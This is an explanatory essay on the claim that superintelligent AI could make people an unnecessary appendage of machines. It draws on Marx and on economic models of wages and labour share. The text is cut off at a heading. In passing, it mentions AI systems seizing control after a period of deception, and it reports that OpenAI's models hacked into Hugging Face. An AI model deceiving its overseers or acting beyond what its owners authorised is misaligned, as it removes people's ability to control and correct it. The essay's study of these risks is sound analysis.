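# People as an Unnecessary Appendage of Machines: Superintelligence, Human Labour and Human Agency

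## What the claim says

Karl Marx wrote that factory work made the worker an appendage of the machine. The newer fear is that superintelligence would make people an unnecessary appendage. Artificial intelligence (AI) would become able to run farms, offices, factories and perhaps governments without human help, and people would then lose their wages, bargaining power and say over the future.

Two examples show the difference between a necessary and an unnecessary appendage of a machine. The first is a worker who minds a spinning frame in a nineteenth-century cotton mill. The frame sets her pace. She walks when it moves, joins the threads when they break, and has little to decide. But only a person can join the threads, so if she and the others on her floor walk out, the frames stop and the owner loses money until they come back. The second works, some years from now, for a firm whose AI systems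 order the stock, set the prices and answer the customers. A few times an hour he approves a decision that comes up on his screen, and the approval is filed. If he stayed at home, the firm would do just as well, perhaps slightly better, since the orders would go out sooner.

The machine sets the mill hand's work but would stop without her, so she is a necessary appendage. The man at the screen is an unnecessary one, because the system would run as well or better if he left. His job is much easier than hers, but refusing to do it would give him no leverage.

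In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines a machine that makes widgets but that people must still load with raw material. Loading takes perhaps 1% of the effort of making widgets by hand, so the same workers can stay busy by producing a hundred times as many. They are still needed because the machine can't load itself. Amodei doubts that such limitations will last with AI, because developers collect the tasks their models fail at and train the next model on them.

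So need comes in degrees, which a bargaining model in Mohseni (2026), *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, quantifies. In the model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could still produce if people stopped contributing. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most a share 1 − θ to keep them contributing. If it could produce 95% alone, people can get at most 5%, and if θ = 1 they get nothing. In the model, when several identical groups of people can supply the same input, they also undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had if talks broke down. The mill hand was in that position when she bargained alone, because the mill could replace her with another worker. Her power came from walking out with everyone else.

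### The terms, and where AI stands

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar, met by AI that can do practically all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Definitions of AGI vary. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure with tasks adapted from human psychological tests. OpenAI's charter uses "most economically valuable work" as the measure, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that it is unclear which tasks qualify and how many make up "most".

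Both terms concern thinking, and neither implies a machine that can do physical work such as unblocking a drain or lifting a patient. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, Replacement AI, for systems that also do physical tasks and make human labour economically obsolete. Strictly speaking, the claim requires Replacement AI. A superintelligence without robots would leave plumbers in work, at least until someone built robots to its designs. But cheap AGI with good robots could make most people unnecessary even if it didn't outperform the best people at anything.

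The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, rather than to owners of capital such as shareholders and landlords. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. Compute is the computing power that runs AI systems. Economists count it as an input to production, like land or machinery.

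Bargaining power is the ability to win better terms by threatening to withhold something others need. Agency is the ability to make choices that affect one's own life and the shared future. Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and it can happen even to people who live well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a permanent form of disempowerment that could arrive "despite continued biological survival and material prosperity".

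By late 2026, AI systems had proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list these feats in *From AGI to ASI* and argue that such work will become much cheaper. They estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under a thousand in ten. The projection assumes a decade of steady trends, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced systems may need far more compute. They also expect that some intellectual tasks may still require people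 and hold up the rest. But their argument about cost applies to what AI can already do, so it doesn't depend on a further breakthrough.

### Four links

The argument from capable machines to unneeded people has four steps:

1. AI comes to do practically all work better or more cheaply than people.
2. Human labour then loses most of its price or its share of income.
3. People who are not needed lose bargaining power and political influence.
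4. Institutions then neglect them or keep them as dependants.

Each step can fail even if all the earlier ones hold, so evidence of a brilliant mathematical AI, for example, does little to settle whether the final step holds.

Earlier machines also did old jobs better than people, and people found new ones. Amodei recalls that 250 years ago 90% of Americans lived on farms, and that their descendants moved into factories and then offices as machines took over farm work. Those workers could find other jobs because a machine such as a thresher did only one task. He argues that AI substitutes for human labour in general, so it will also be good at the new jobs that would ordinarily replace the old ones. Some human work might survive because firms adopt technology slowly, much labour is physical, and customers sometimes want a person. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emphasises the last reason,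 arguing that people's care for other people gives humans a lasting advantage. Amodei, who is less certain on this point than on others, accepts that a human touch matters for some tasks but doubts that there are enough of them to employ nearly everyone.

Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it to workers (the figures are invented). AI then raises output to 1,000, and workers get 100. If the number of workers has not changed, the average worker earns two-thirds more, but the labour share has dropped from 60% to 10%. Wages in this world are good, but workers matter much less to the people who run it. In the harsher case, wages fall outright. Mohseni cites work by economists showing that once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. If two dollars of compute can do an hour of bookkeeping,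 no firm will pay a bookkeeper more than two dollars for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey, warns that AI labour flooding the market could push wages below subsistence.

One objection to this rests on the law of comparative advantage, by which two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith, whose view Mohseni summarises, argues that well-paid jobs could persist for most people because the total amount of AI is limited, and it makes sense to reserve a scarce resource for its best use. Smith allows one exception. If energy can be turned into more computing, buyers of compute may outbid people for the energy they need to live. Amodei argues that when an AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, even a tiny cost of dealing with the person can exceed the value of the deal. Even when people do gain from trade,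 the gains can be too small to live on.

The step from wages to power depends on what people can refuse to do. Workers can strike, and governments that depend on taxes from work have a reason to keep workers productive. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and Amodei thinks this limits how repressive present-day autocracies can be, because they need people to carry out their orders. He also thinks democracy is ultimately backed by the fact that the economy cannot operate without the population as a whole. In a passage that Mohseni quotes, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes the same connection more hopefully, writing that where AI complements people, they "remain indispensable for value creation and retain bargaining power", in politics as well as at work.

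An obvious objection is that the right to vote does not depend on usefulness. A retired person's ballot counts for as much as a surgeon's, and courts protect people who have never held a job. The disagreement is over whether such rights depend on the population as a whole being indispensable, which no country has yet had to test. Mohseni replies that somebody must enforce the law. If the enforcer is an AI, or whoever controls one, people's rights depend on whether that enforcer cares about them.

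Neglect does not follow from weakness alone either. Parents care for infants who have no leverage over them, and a very rich economy could keep everyone in comfort for a small part of its output. Amodei suggests that companies might go on paying employees long after they have stopped providing economic value in the traditional sense. People would then be dependants, though their lives may be pleasant. A passage quoted in *The AI Risk Spectrum* expresses the opposite fear, of a new class "devoid of any economic, political or even artistic value". Mohseni concedes that growth makes people cheap to keep, but notes that this gives an indifferent AI no reason to keep them. Such an AI could leave people worse off without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

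### Who ends up with the power

If most people lose their influence, someone or something else gains it, and the two versions of the argument differ over who or what that is. In one, a few human owners of AI hold the power. The systems follow instructions, and the problem is who gives them. Amodei compares today's largest fortune with John D. Rockefeller's, which at its peak was about 2% of US national output. The same share would be around $600 billion today. By January 2026 the richest person in the world already had roughly $700 billion, before most of AI's economic effects had arrived. Mohseni's bargaining model also covers this version if the people who control the AI replace it as the party everyone else bargains with, and their care for everyone else replaces the AI's. Those who control something the AI needs, such as chips or data centres, can keep their leverage long after ordinary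 workers have lost theirs.

In the other version, no human holds the power. Owners may keep legal title to the systems, but the systems act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to direct them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a short scenario in which unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, pledging their earnings to charity and small dividends to their creators. Without breaking any laws, they become the main producers, then the main consumers, then the majority of voters. A few people who own robots still matter to the economy where the law allows it, but everyone else has little influence, even collectively.

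The owners' version could turn into the other one. An owner who lacks the time or understanding to question what the systems recommend, and who would lose business by slowing them down, is in much the same position as the man at the approval screen. The two versions call for different remedies. Spreading the ownership of AI widely would address the complaint that a few people own it all, but it would do little if the owners no longer decide anything.

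### Takeover and misuse

Both versions of the claim about unneeded people require only that employers, officials and customers keep choosing the cheaper or better option. Neither needs the events that most people associate with AI catastrophe, which are a sudden takeover and misuse. In a takeover, AI systems seize control from the people who run them, perhaps after a period of deception. In misuse, a person directs AI at a harmful end, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the system works as its user intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risks along similar lines. According to a summary by the sustainable-development institute IISD, its three categories are malicious use, malfunctions, which include loss of control, and systemic risks, which include effects on labour markets and human autonomy.

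The slower process has to be proved separately. In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, people hand important decisions to AI, their agency wears away, and they lose any realistic way back. Delegation alone is not enough to cause this, they argue, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A patient who lets an AI choose her medicine has not lost her agency if she can still change doctors. The approver, by contrast, still signs with formal authority but has lost the influence that used to come with it.

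The boundary with misuse is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Amodei treats disempowerment by AI, by a government's use of force and by concentrated wealth as three separate dangers. But a ruler who replaces soldiers with autonomous drones both misuses AI and makes the soldiers unnecessary, so they lose their power to refuse orders along with their jobs.

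## Marx on the worker as a part of the machine

The image of the appendage dates from 1848, when Marx and Engels described the effects of machinery and the division of labour on factory work in *Manifesto of the Communist Party*. The worker "becomes an appendage of the machine", they wrote, and needs only the simplest and "most easily acquired knack". Because almost anyone can learn such a job, they argued, an employer has to pay only enough for workers to survive and raise their replacements.

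But Marx and Engels also thought the factory made workers stronger, because it crowded them together and gave them similar work and pay, which made it easier for them to organise. They credited organised workers with the English law that limited the working day to ten hours.

### The tool and the machine

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx explained in more detail how machinery reverses the relation between a worker and an instrument. A hand spinner can manage only as many spindles as her body allows. People in Germany once tried to make one spinner work two wheels at once, using both hands and both feet, but this proved too difficult. The spinning jenny ran 12 to 18 spindles from the start. Marx considers the jenny a machine, whether or not steam drives it, because the tool has moved from a person's hand into a mechanism. A person who turns its crank only supplies power, which water or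 steam could supply instead.

The worker's skill moves into the mechanism along with the tool. A craftsman moves his tool, while a factory hand has to follow the movements of the machine, so that "the machine makes use of him". Marx calls the factory worker a "living appendage" of a lifeless mechanism. Because the motion comes from the machinery, the owner can swap one worker for another without stopping production. Between 1848 and 1850, during a fight over limits on working hours, manufacturers moved people on and off the machines in relays while the machines kept running. Kautsky notes in *The Economic Doctrines of Karl Marx* that an employer couldn't replace workers in the older hand workshops overnight, and that these workers knew this and tried to keep the work dependent on their skill.

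Marx blamed the way owners used machines, not the machines themselves. He thought it took workers time and experience to learn to attack that use instead of the machines.

### Stepping to the side

Marx had imagined a later stage in notebooks of 1857–58, published in English in 1973 as the *Grundrisse*. In a passage now known as the "Fragment on Machines", the worker becomes a "watchman and regulator" who "steps to the side of the production process instead of being its chief actor". Output then depends less on how many hours people work than on science and its applications. Marx describes machines as knowledge in physical form, and uses the English phrase "general intellect" for the social knowledge that comes to govern production.

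Marx saw a threat and a promise in this. The threat is that whoever owns the machines comes to own the knowledge and skill that a whole society has built up. Dillow (2026), in *Marx on AI*, quotes the writer Cory Doctorow making the same complaint about AI. Doctorow says its sellers offer bosses a way to package workers' skill and discernment and put them into "a pliable automaton". The promise is that if society needs very little labour, everyone could spend the time saved on art, science and their own development. Marx also thought that capitalism would break down at this stage, because it would still measure wealth by labour time when labour time no longer produced most of the wealth.

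Marx's watchman is much like a person who approves an AI system's decisions on a screen. Marx still calls direct labour "indispensable but subordinate" because somebody has to supervise the machine and guard against interruptions, but a superintelligence could do that too.

### The reserve army

Marx comes closest to describing people who aren't needed in chapter 25 of *Capital*, where he writes about an "industrial reserve army" of unemployed and half-employed workers. As firms grow, they spend a larger share of their capital on machines and materials and a smaller share on wages. In his example, the share spent on wages falls from a half to an eighth, so total capital would have to quadruple to restore the original wage bill. Marx accepts that employment can still rise, but thinks it rises too slowly to absorb everyone looking for work.

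Economists of Marx's day argued that machinery frees enough money to employ the workers it displaces. Marx answers with the example of a carpet factory that pays 100 men £30 a year each. The owner dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 he saves on machinery, so he can't use that money to hire anyone. Some of it pays the mechanics who build the machines, but the rest covers materials and the machine-maker's profit, so it supports fewer workers than before. The mechanics will have no more work from this factory until the machines wear out.

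The reserve army is useful to employers. When a new industry such as the railways expands, it can hire many people at short notice without taking them from other work. The unemployed also hold down the pay of those with jobs. In the 1850s, so many labourers left the English countryside for railways, mines and factories that weekly farm wages in Wiltshire rose from seven shillings to eight. The farmers then brought in more machinery, and soon there were too many labourers again.

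Marx puts paupers at the bottom of the reserve army. Some can work, and the orphans among them found jobs quickly in the boom of 1860. Others are too old, sick or badly injured to work. He calls pauperism the "dead weight" of the reserve army but still considers it a condition of capitalist wealth.

With superintelligence, the reserve of unemployed workers would lose both of its uses. A firm could expand by running more copies of an AI system, and if it paid no wages, it would have no reason to keep wages down. Healthy adults would then be in the same economic position as Marx's injured workers, except that no recovery or retraining would get them hired.

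### What a strike could stop

The factory workers Marx described had little control over their work, but they could stop it. Blake, in *An American Looks at Karl Marx*, quotes a manufacturer who said that any man who left his mill made a $500,000 investment worthless. Partial automation can increase this power, since each remaining worker can stop more machinery.

Marx calls machinery the owners' most powerful weapon against strikes. James Nasmyth, who invented the steam hammer, told a government commission that after the long engineers' strikes of 1851 he brought in self-acting tools, cut the number of grown men he employed from 1,500 to 750, and considerably increased his profits. Writing about an automatic spinning machine, Andrew Ure, an admirer of the factory system, said that with the help of science "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility".

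But Nasmyth still needed 750 men. Cotton mills in the United Kingdom added 1.6 million spindles and lost about 50,000 workers between 1861 and 1868, but they still employed 400,000 people who could strike. Complete automation differs from everything Marx observed because it leaves nobody whose absence would stop the machines.

A second difference is that strikers have no obvious way to appeal to an AI system that does what its owner tells it. A strike fails if the employer can hire other people, so Marx valued unions that organised the employed and the unemployed together. Strikers could appeal to the unemployed, who were workers with the same interests.

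Marx and Engels expected workers to take control of production, using the numbers and organisation that the factory would give them. But if workers lose their leverage before they win control of the machines, Marx's account contains nobody else with both the motive and the strength to take the machines from their owners.

### Would full automation end profit?

In Marx's theory, an owner who got rid of all his workers would also lose his profit. The theory holds that a product's value depends on the labour time normally needed to make it. A machine gradually passes on the value of the labour that built it to the goods it produces, but only living workers add new value. They add more than they receive in wages, and the difference, which Marx calls surplus value, is the source of profit.

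Suppose that workers add twice as much value as they are paid, and that the owners spend 80 in each case. The figures are invented:

| | Machines and materials | Wages | Surplus value | Return on spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little automation | 60 | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| Much automation | 75 | 5 | 5 | about 6% |
| Full automation | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

According to an article on the socialist website Counterfire, owners would still automate because each firm can gain an advantage over its competitors. The first firm to automate has lower costs, while the market price still reflects its competitors' higher costs. Once the others automate too, the advantage disappears and the rate of profit falls across the economy.

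Most economists reject this theory of value. Since the late nineteenth century, they have explained prices by how much buyers want a good and how scarce it is, and they treat machines and land as productive in their own right. If 100 robots can build 110 new ones before they wear out, without any human labour, their owner gains ten robots. He can rent his robots out at a profit as long as robots remain scarce.

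A Marxist can answer that the extra robots are wealth, because they are useful, but not value in Marx's sense. Competing owners would keep building robots until the price only covered the cost of making them. Many economists would agree that competition wears away profits on anything that is easy to copy. But they would expect people who own what others can't copy, such as land or patents, to keep earning income from it. Full automation could therefore leave some owners very rich even if ordinary profits disappeared.

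Marxists also disagree with one another. Heinrich (2013), in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, argues that Marx was mistaken to predict a breakdown in the *Grundrisse* and later corrected himself. Marx was writing during the economic crisis of 1857 and expected it to bring capitalism down, but the crisis soon passed and capitalism came out stronger. In *Capital*, he describes the same growth of machinery and science without predicting that it will end production for profit. Owners care about the surplus they can get from a product, which they can increase while making the product cheaper. Heinrich's argument works when direct labour is shrinking, but it is harder to apply when there is no labour left to produce a surplus.

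Heinrich also points out that capitalism limits automation, because a firm will install a machine only if it adds less to the cost of each product than it saves in wages. Pompougnac (2026), in *AI and the Class Struggle*, uses a similar argument to cast doubt on mass automation altogether. He claims that capitalism pushes down pay until people cost less than machines, and gives the example of textile production, which moved to barely automated factories in countries such as Bangladesh. This explains well why firms often leave available technology unused. But it is a weak guarantee against future automation, because people need enough pay to live on, while the computing cost of a given AI task keeps falling.

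In *Free Robot Labour*, Kelly, a philosopher at Vassar College, questions the assumption that only humans can do the kind of labour that creates value. *Free Robot Labour!* (Hughes, 2026) summarises his view that advanced AI agents could become real labourers and produce surplus value, in which case profit would survive without human workers. Kelly thinks capitalists would have reasons to let such agents sell their own labour, as insecure human workers do, and that the agents would then become comrades in the struggle against capitalism. Strikers could then appeal to them, but only if the AI systems had interests of their own and some freedom to act on them. Kelly also considers a future of "Artificial Feudalism", in which AI systems do real labour but stay tied to existing platforms and property relations.

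None of these answers restores the bargaining power of people who are no longer needed. Even if full automation ended profit, the owners would still have the machines and could use their output without selling it.

### Marxists on today's AI

Left-wing writers also disagree about whether machines this capable are coming. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) argues that current technology is on track for AGI and criticises other socialists for dismissing the idea as Silicon Valley marketing. He expects machines that can do practically any human job, including physical work, by 2040, and thinks they will bring "a new phase of class struggle". He grants that there is an AI bubble and that many of AI's recent mathematical results apply known techniques in new places. But he points out that machines couldn't do such things a year earlier.

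Costello (2026), in *Beyond the Hype*, takes the opposite approach. He calls "artificial intelligence" a clever marketing term and stresses that language models are programs trained on huge amounts of data to predict suitable responses. Morley (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares people who expect superintelligence soon with religious sects awaiting the second coming of Christ. Yet his article opens with two paragraphs that ChatGPT wrote in his style in under ten seconds, and he admits they are convincing. Costello's account of how the models work is broadly right, but it doesn't show what they can or can't do. Villarreal has better evidence on that question, because AI systems trained this way have since solved famous mathematical problems. His date of 2040 is still a guess, particularly for physical work.

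Dillow is more interested in who decides how to use machines than in how clever the machines are. He objects to writers who ask what "we" will do with technology, because in his view capitalists make that choice in their own interests. Some of the technology he cites shifted power without being very intelligent, such as the cameras and barcode scanners that let firms watch low-paid staff more closely. An Amazon warehouse worker who packed goods that robots brought to her "felt more like a machine than ever". Dillow concludes that people who seem to work for an algorithm really work for whoever owns and controls it.

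This fits the version of the argument in which a few owners hold the power, and it explains how workers can become worse off long before AI can replace them. It fits less well if the owners lose control too. Dillow mentions that OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He treats the apparent independence of such systems as an illusion that hides capitalists' power. But if a system does something its owners neither ordered nor wanted, their ownership doesn't explain why it did so.

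## Economic models of when human labour stops being needed

The first two steps in the argument, from capable AI to cheap human labour, are economic. Several economists have modelled how wages would change if AI could do practically all work. Their results range from wages halving every two years to wages ending up higher than before, depending mostly on what they assume will stay scarce when labour is no longer scarce.

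### Splitting work into tasks

Most of these models treat the economy as a long list of tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some. Automation means that machines become able to do one more.

Suppose making a chair takes ten tasks, and a workshop has ten people who do one each. Machines take over five of the tasks. If the owner has plenty of machines and keeps all the workers, two people can work on each remaining task, and the workshop makes twice as many chairs. Each person's work is worth more, so wages can rise. When machines do nine tasks, all ten people work on the last one, and output is ten times what it was at the start. Once machines can do the tenth task too, a worker adds only what another machine would add, and the owner has no reason to pay the worker more than the machine costs.

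Wages can start to fall before machines can do every task. If machines can do nine out of ten tasks but there are too few of them, they are spread thinly over those nine while people crowd into the tenth, where an extra worker adds very little output.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, express this idea as a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of labour and machinery. Call the number of workers L, the number of machines K and the fraction of tasks that machines can do Φ. If one task is a poor replacement for another, a simple case of their formula is

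Y = 1 / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

where Y is output. The first term in the brackets is large when machines are spread thinly, and the second when people are, so a shortage of either holds output back. The wage equals the output that one more worker would add. With ten machines for every worker (an invented ratio), the formula gives these results:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
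|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage peaks when machines can do 70% of tasks and returns to its starting level under full automation. Korinek and Suh also try a version in which tasks are even harder to substitute for one another. In that version, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards they fall by about 85%.

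The table keeps the number of machines fixed, but owners would build more of them as automation made them profitable. Extra machines raise wages because they make labour the scarce input again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment. With their numbers, if some tasks always remain for people, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, investment is too slow to keep labour scarce. Once machines can do every task, no amount of investment keeps the wage above the return on a machine.

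So it matters a great deal whether the list of tasks ever ends. Korinek and Suh consider both possibilities. If people do some work of unlimited complexity, machines could improve forever without being able to do all of it. But a human brain has finite computing power, which suggests that the list does end. New jobs don't obviously make it longer. Prompt engineering, for example, means writing instructions for AI systems, and it combines older tasks such as defining a goal, reading a result and deciding whether to try again.

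Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace, much as they did over the past century. If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated, while growth settles at 18% a year. If machines can do everything after only five years, wages collapse after about three years. In the fourth future, AI quickly takes over much of the work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse here too, but owners keep adding machines, and around the ninth year labour becomes scarce again relative to machines and wages recover. A sudden fall in wages therefore wouldn't prove that people had become permanently unnecessary.

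### How easily machines can replace people

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap one input for another. Suppose machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers. If the elasticity is 2, firms use about 2% more machines per worker, so the share of income going to machines rises. If it is 0.5, firms use only about 0.5% more, and that share falls. If it is 1, the share stays the same.

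In a larger example, people and machines each start with half of national income, and the number of machines then grows a hundredfold while the number of people stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, the labour share falls from 50% to 9%, but output grows about thirtyfold, so the average wage rises to 5.5 times its starting level. With an elasticity of 0.5, output only doubles, because there are too few people to work with all the machines, and the labour share rises to 99%.

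Wages can rise even as labour's share of income vanishes, a combination that Autor and Kausik (2026) set out to explain in *Resolving the automation paradox*. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. At that point, AI and workers are such close substitutes that they mostly compete for the same buildings and equipment.

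These results are about adding machines that do the same kinds of work. When machines learn new tasks, they can reduce the labour share even if the elasticity is low. According to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), when the elasticity between tasks is 1, labour's share of an industry's costs equals the fraction of tasks that machines haven't taken over. If machines do 80% of the tasks, wages make up 20% of the costs. With other elasticities, the share also depends on wages and the price of machines.

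Once machines can do every task, the difficulty of replacing one task with another no longer matters, because a machine can replace a person in any of them. Korinek and Suh's formula then simplifies to Y = K + L, apart from a constant for the level of technology. The labour share becomes L/(K + L), which falls towards zero as owners add machines.

### The wage ceiling

The cost of the compute that could replace a worker sets a ceiling on the worker's wage, as in the earlier example of the bookkeeper. If AI needs c units of compute to do an hour of the job, and each unit costs p dollars, the ceiling is c × p dollars an hour, because firms would save money by switching to AI at any higher wage.

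Any extra cost of using AI, such as checking its work, raises the ceiling on wages. Competition among workers can push wages below that ceiling. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) includes the ceiling in a model with several kinds of worker. Workers whom AI can replace earn a wage equal to the price of AI, while workers whom AI companies still need to produce AI gain relative to them.

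In an example with invented numbers, a worker earns $30 an hour and needs $12 of that to cover rent, food and other basics. An AI system uses $60 of compute to do an hour of the same work, and this cost halves every year.

| Year | Wage ceiling | Effect on the worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | None; the worker is cheaper |
| 1 | $30 | None yet; the costs are equal |
| 2 | $15 | Pay halves but still covers the basics |
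| 3 | $7.50 | Pay no longer covers the basics |
| 5 | $1.88 | Pay covers less than a sixth of the basics |

The pay of the worker in the table doesn't change for a year, then falls by three-quarters over the next two. If compute costs fell fourfold every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed AI task, the ceiling would be $3.75 by the second year. AI should also make many things cheaper, but even if the cost of living fell by 20% a year, the worker's pay would cover it for only one year longer.

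Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that people who earn too little to eat properly can't work well. If wages fell this low, people without outside support would be unemployed instead of badly paid.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of this argument in the late 1940s. He compared the automatic machine to a slave, since both work without wages, and warned that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept the conditions of slave labour. This ceiling on wages doesn't depend on the machines being slaves, however. When a reader accused the economist Robin Hanson of assuming that intelligent machines would be slaves, Hanson (1998) replied that he had not, and that his results were the same either way. Machines that owned themselves would also bid wages down, as long as people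 could make more of them cheaply and each had to work to pay off the cost of making it.

### What stays scarce

The ceiling falls only while the compute that replaces a worker gets cheaper relative to the things people buy, and economists disagree about whether compute would.

In their simplest long-run model, Korinek and Stiglitz treat machine workers as perfect replacements for human ones and combine both with ordinary capital such as factories. Adding a machine worker lowers human wages at first, and factory owners gain exactly what the workers lose. Over time, higher profits encourage people to build more factories. If factories multiply as fast as machine workers, each worker has as much equipment as before, and the wage doesn't change. Human workers' share of income still goes to zero, because machine workers vastly outnumber them.

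Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a similar result in a more general model. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can reproduce every kind of work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. If all work is essential to growth, output eventually takes the form

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is human work measured by the compute it would take to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of compute. In most economies of the past, people and machines multiplied each other's output. In this one, they simply add to each other. A person earns A times the compute that their work saves, and since A settles at a constant level, the ceiling stops falling.

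The labour share can't exceed H/(Q + H), which tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, eight billion brains together have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all the world's computers. But he also cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴ for computers, which would make the human contribution negligible. The comparison probably overstates people's advantage even today, since an AI system doesn't need to imitate a whole brain to do someone's accounts.

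Restrepo also argues that AGI can't make workers as a group worse off. Suppose a few of them moved to a zone without AGI, produced things the old way and earned what they used to. If that was more than their pay outside, moving them there would raise the economy's total output, which can't happen if competitive markets already make the best use of everyone.

This guarantee covers only total wages, so some workers can lose badly while others gain. It also compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute, so they can fall far from a later peak without breaking it. In the table based on Korinek and Suh's formula, the wage under full automation is no lower than it was without machines, but it is almost 80% below its peak. Restrepo expects an uneven transition if better algorithms, rather than a growing supply of compute, set the pace of automation, because a group of workers' pay drops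 at once when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

The people in the AGI-free zone would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with everyone else for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such resources limit output, though he expects AGI to help expand their supply. Korinek and Stiglitz are more worried, because if machine workers multiply and land doesn't, real wages fall and landowners take the gains. Even workers whose pay held up could be worse off, because rich owners would outbid them for homes in good locations. Korinek and Suh find that a small amount of scarcity is enough to bring wages down. When they give minerals and other fixed resources a 10% share of output, wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its scarcity after 25, even though some tasks always remain for people.

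*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) gives the gloomiest wage forecast. Hanson assumes that the price of computers halves every two years and that doubling all inputs less than doubles output. While computers are expensive, they do only a few jobs and make people's other work more valuable, so wages rise with the economy. Once computers are cheap enough to replace people, wages fall along with computer prices. A salary of $40,000 that halved every two years would be $1,250 after a decade. Hanson thinks wages could drop below what people need to live on if machines can be kept running for less.

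Economic growth in Hanson's example jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year, but workers become poorer. People could still live well if they kept a fixed share of the capital, because their income from it would grow with the economy. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve, while Restrepo in effect assumes the opposite by holding A constant. It is hard to know in advance which assumption is closer to the truth, but because land and energy are limited, Restrepo's stable wage looks more like the favourable case than the likely one.

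Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise again even after a collapse if AI also automates research, because the resulting technological progress keeps making each machine and each worker more productive. They expect scarce resources to slow this down eventually, but they don't model progress and scarcity together.

Shorter-term forecasts look very different. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models the United States up to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. If the economy would have produced 100 without AI, it now produces 132, and workers as a group get about 59 instead of 60. Practically all the extra income goes to owners.

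Pay in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, ends up 11.5% below its path without AI, while pay in all other occupations ends up 34% above. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their scenarios, and their modest one raises GDP by only 1.6%.

### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is the usual reason for expecting people to keep their jobs however good AI becomes. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin discuss whether an AGI might trade with people for this reason, as people might trade with useful ants.

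Suppose one chip can produce either 100 medical diagnoses or 10 letters an hour, while a person can produce one of either (the numbers are invented). The chip gives up ten diagnoses for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only one, so it makes sense for the person to write letters. An hour of her writing saves a tenth of an hour on the chip. Her time is therefore worth up to $50 an hour if an hour on the chip costs $500, but only up to 50 cents if it costs $5.

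Comparative advantage gives the worker a job at either price of compute, but her wage is still limited to the cost of the compute she saves, in the work where she saves the most. Noah Smith argues that scarce compute will keep pay high, which is correct if compute stays expensive enough. In Restrepo's model, compute always keeps some value because there is always something else to do with it.

Restrepo also argues that AI would not specialise and leave whole occupations to people. AI would be like a very large country trading with a tiny one. The large country usually makes both goods and sets their relative price. AI would likewise do work that people do, such as writing letters, and people would have to match its price.

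### Essential tasks and physical work

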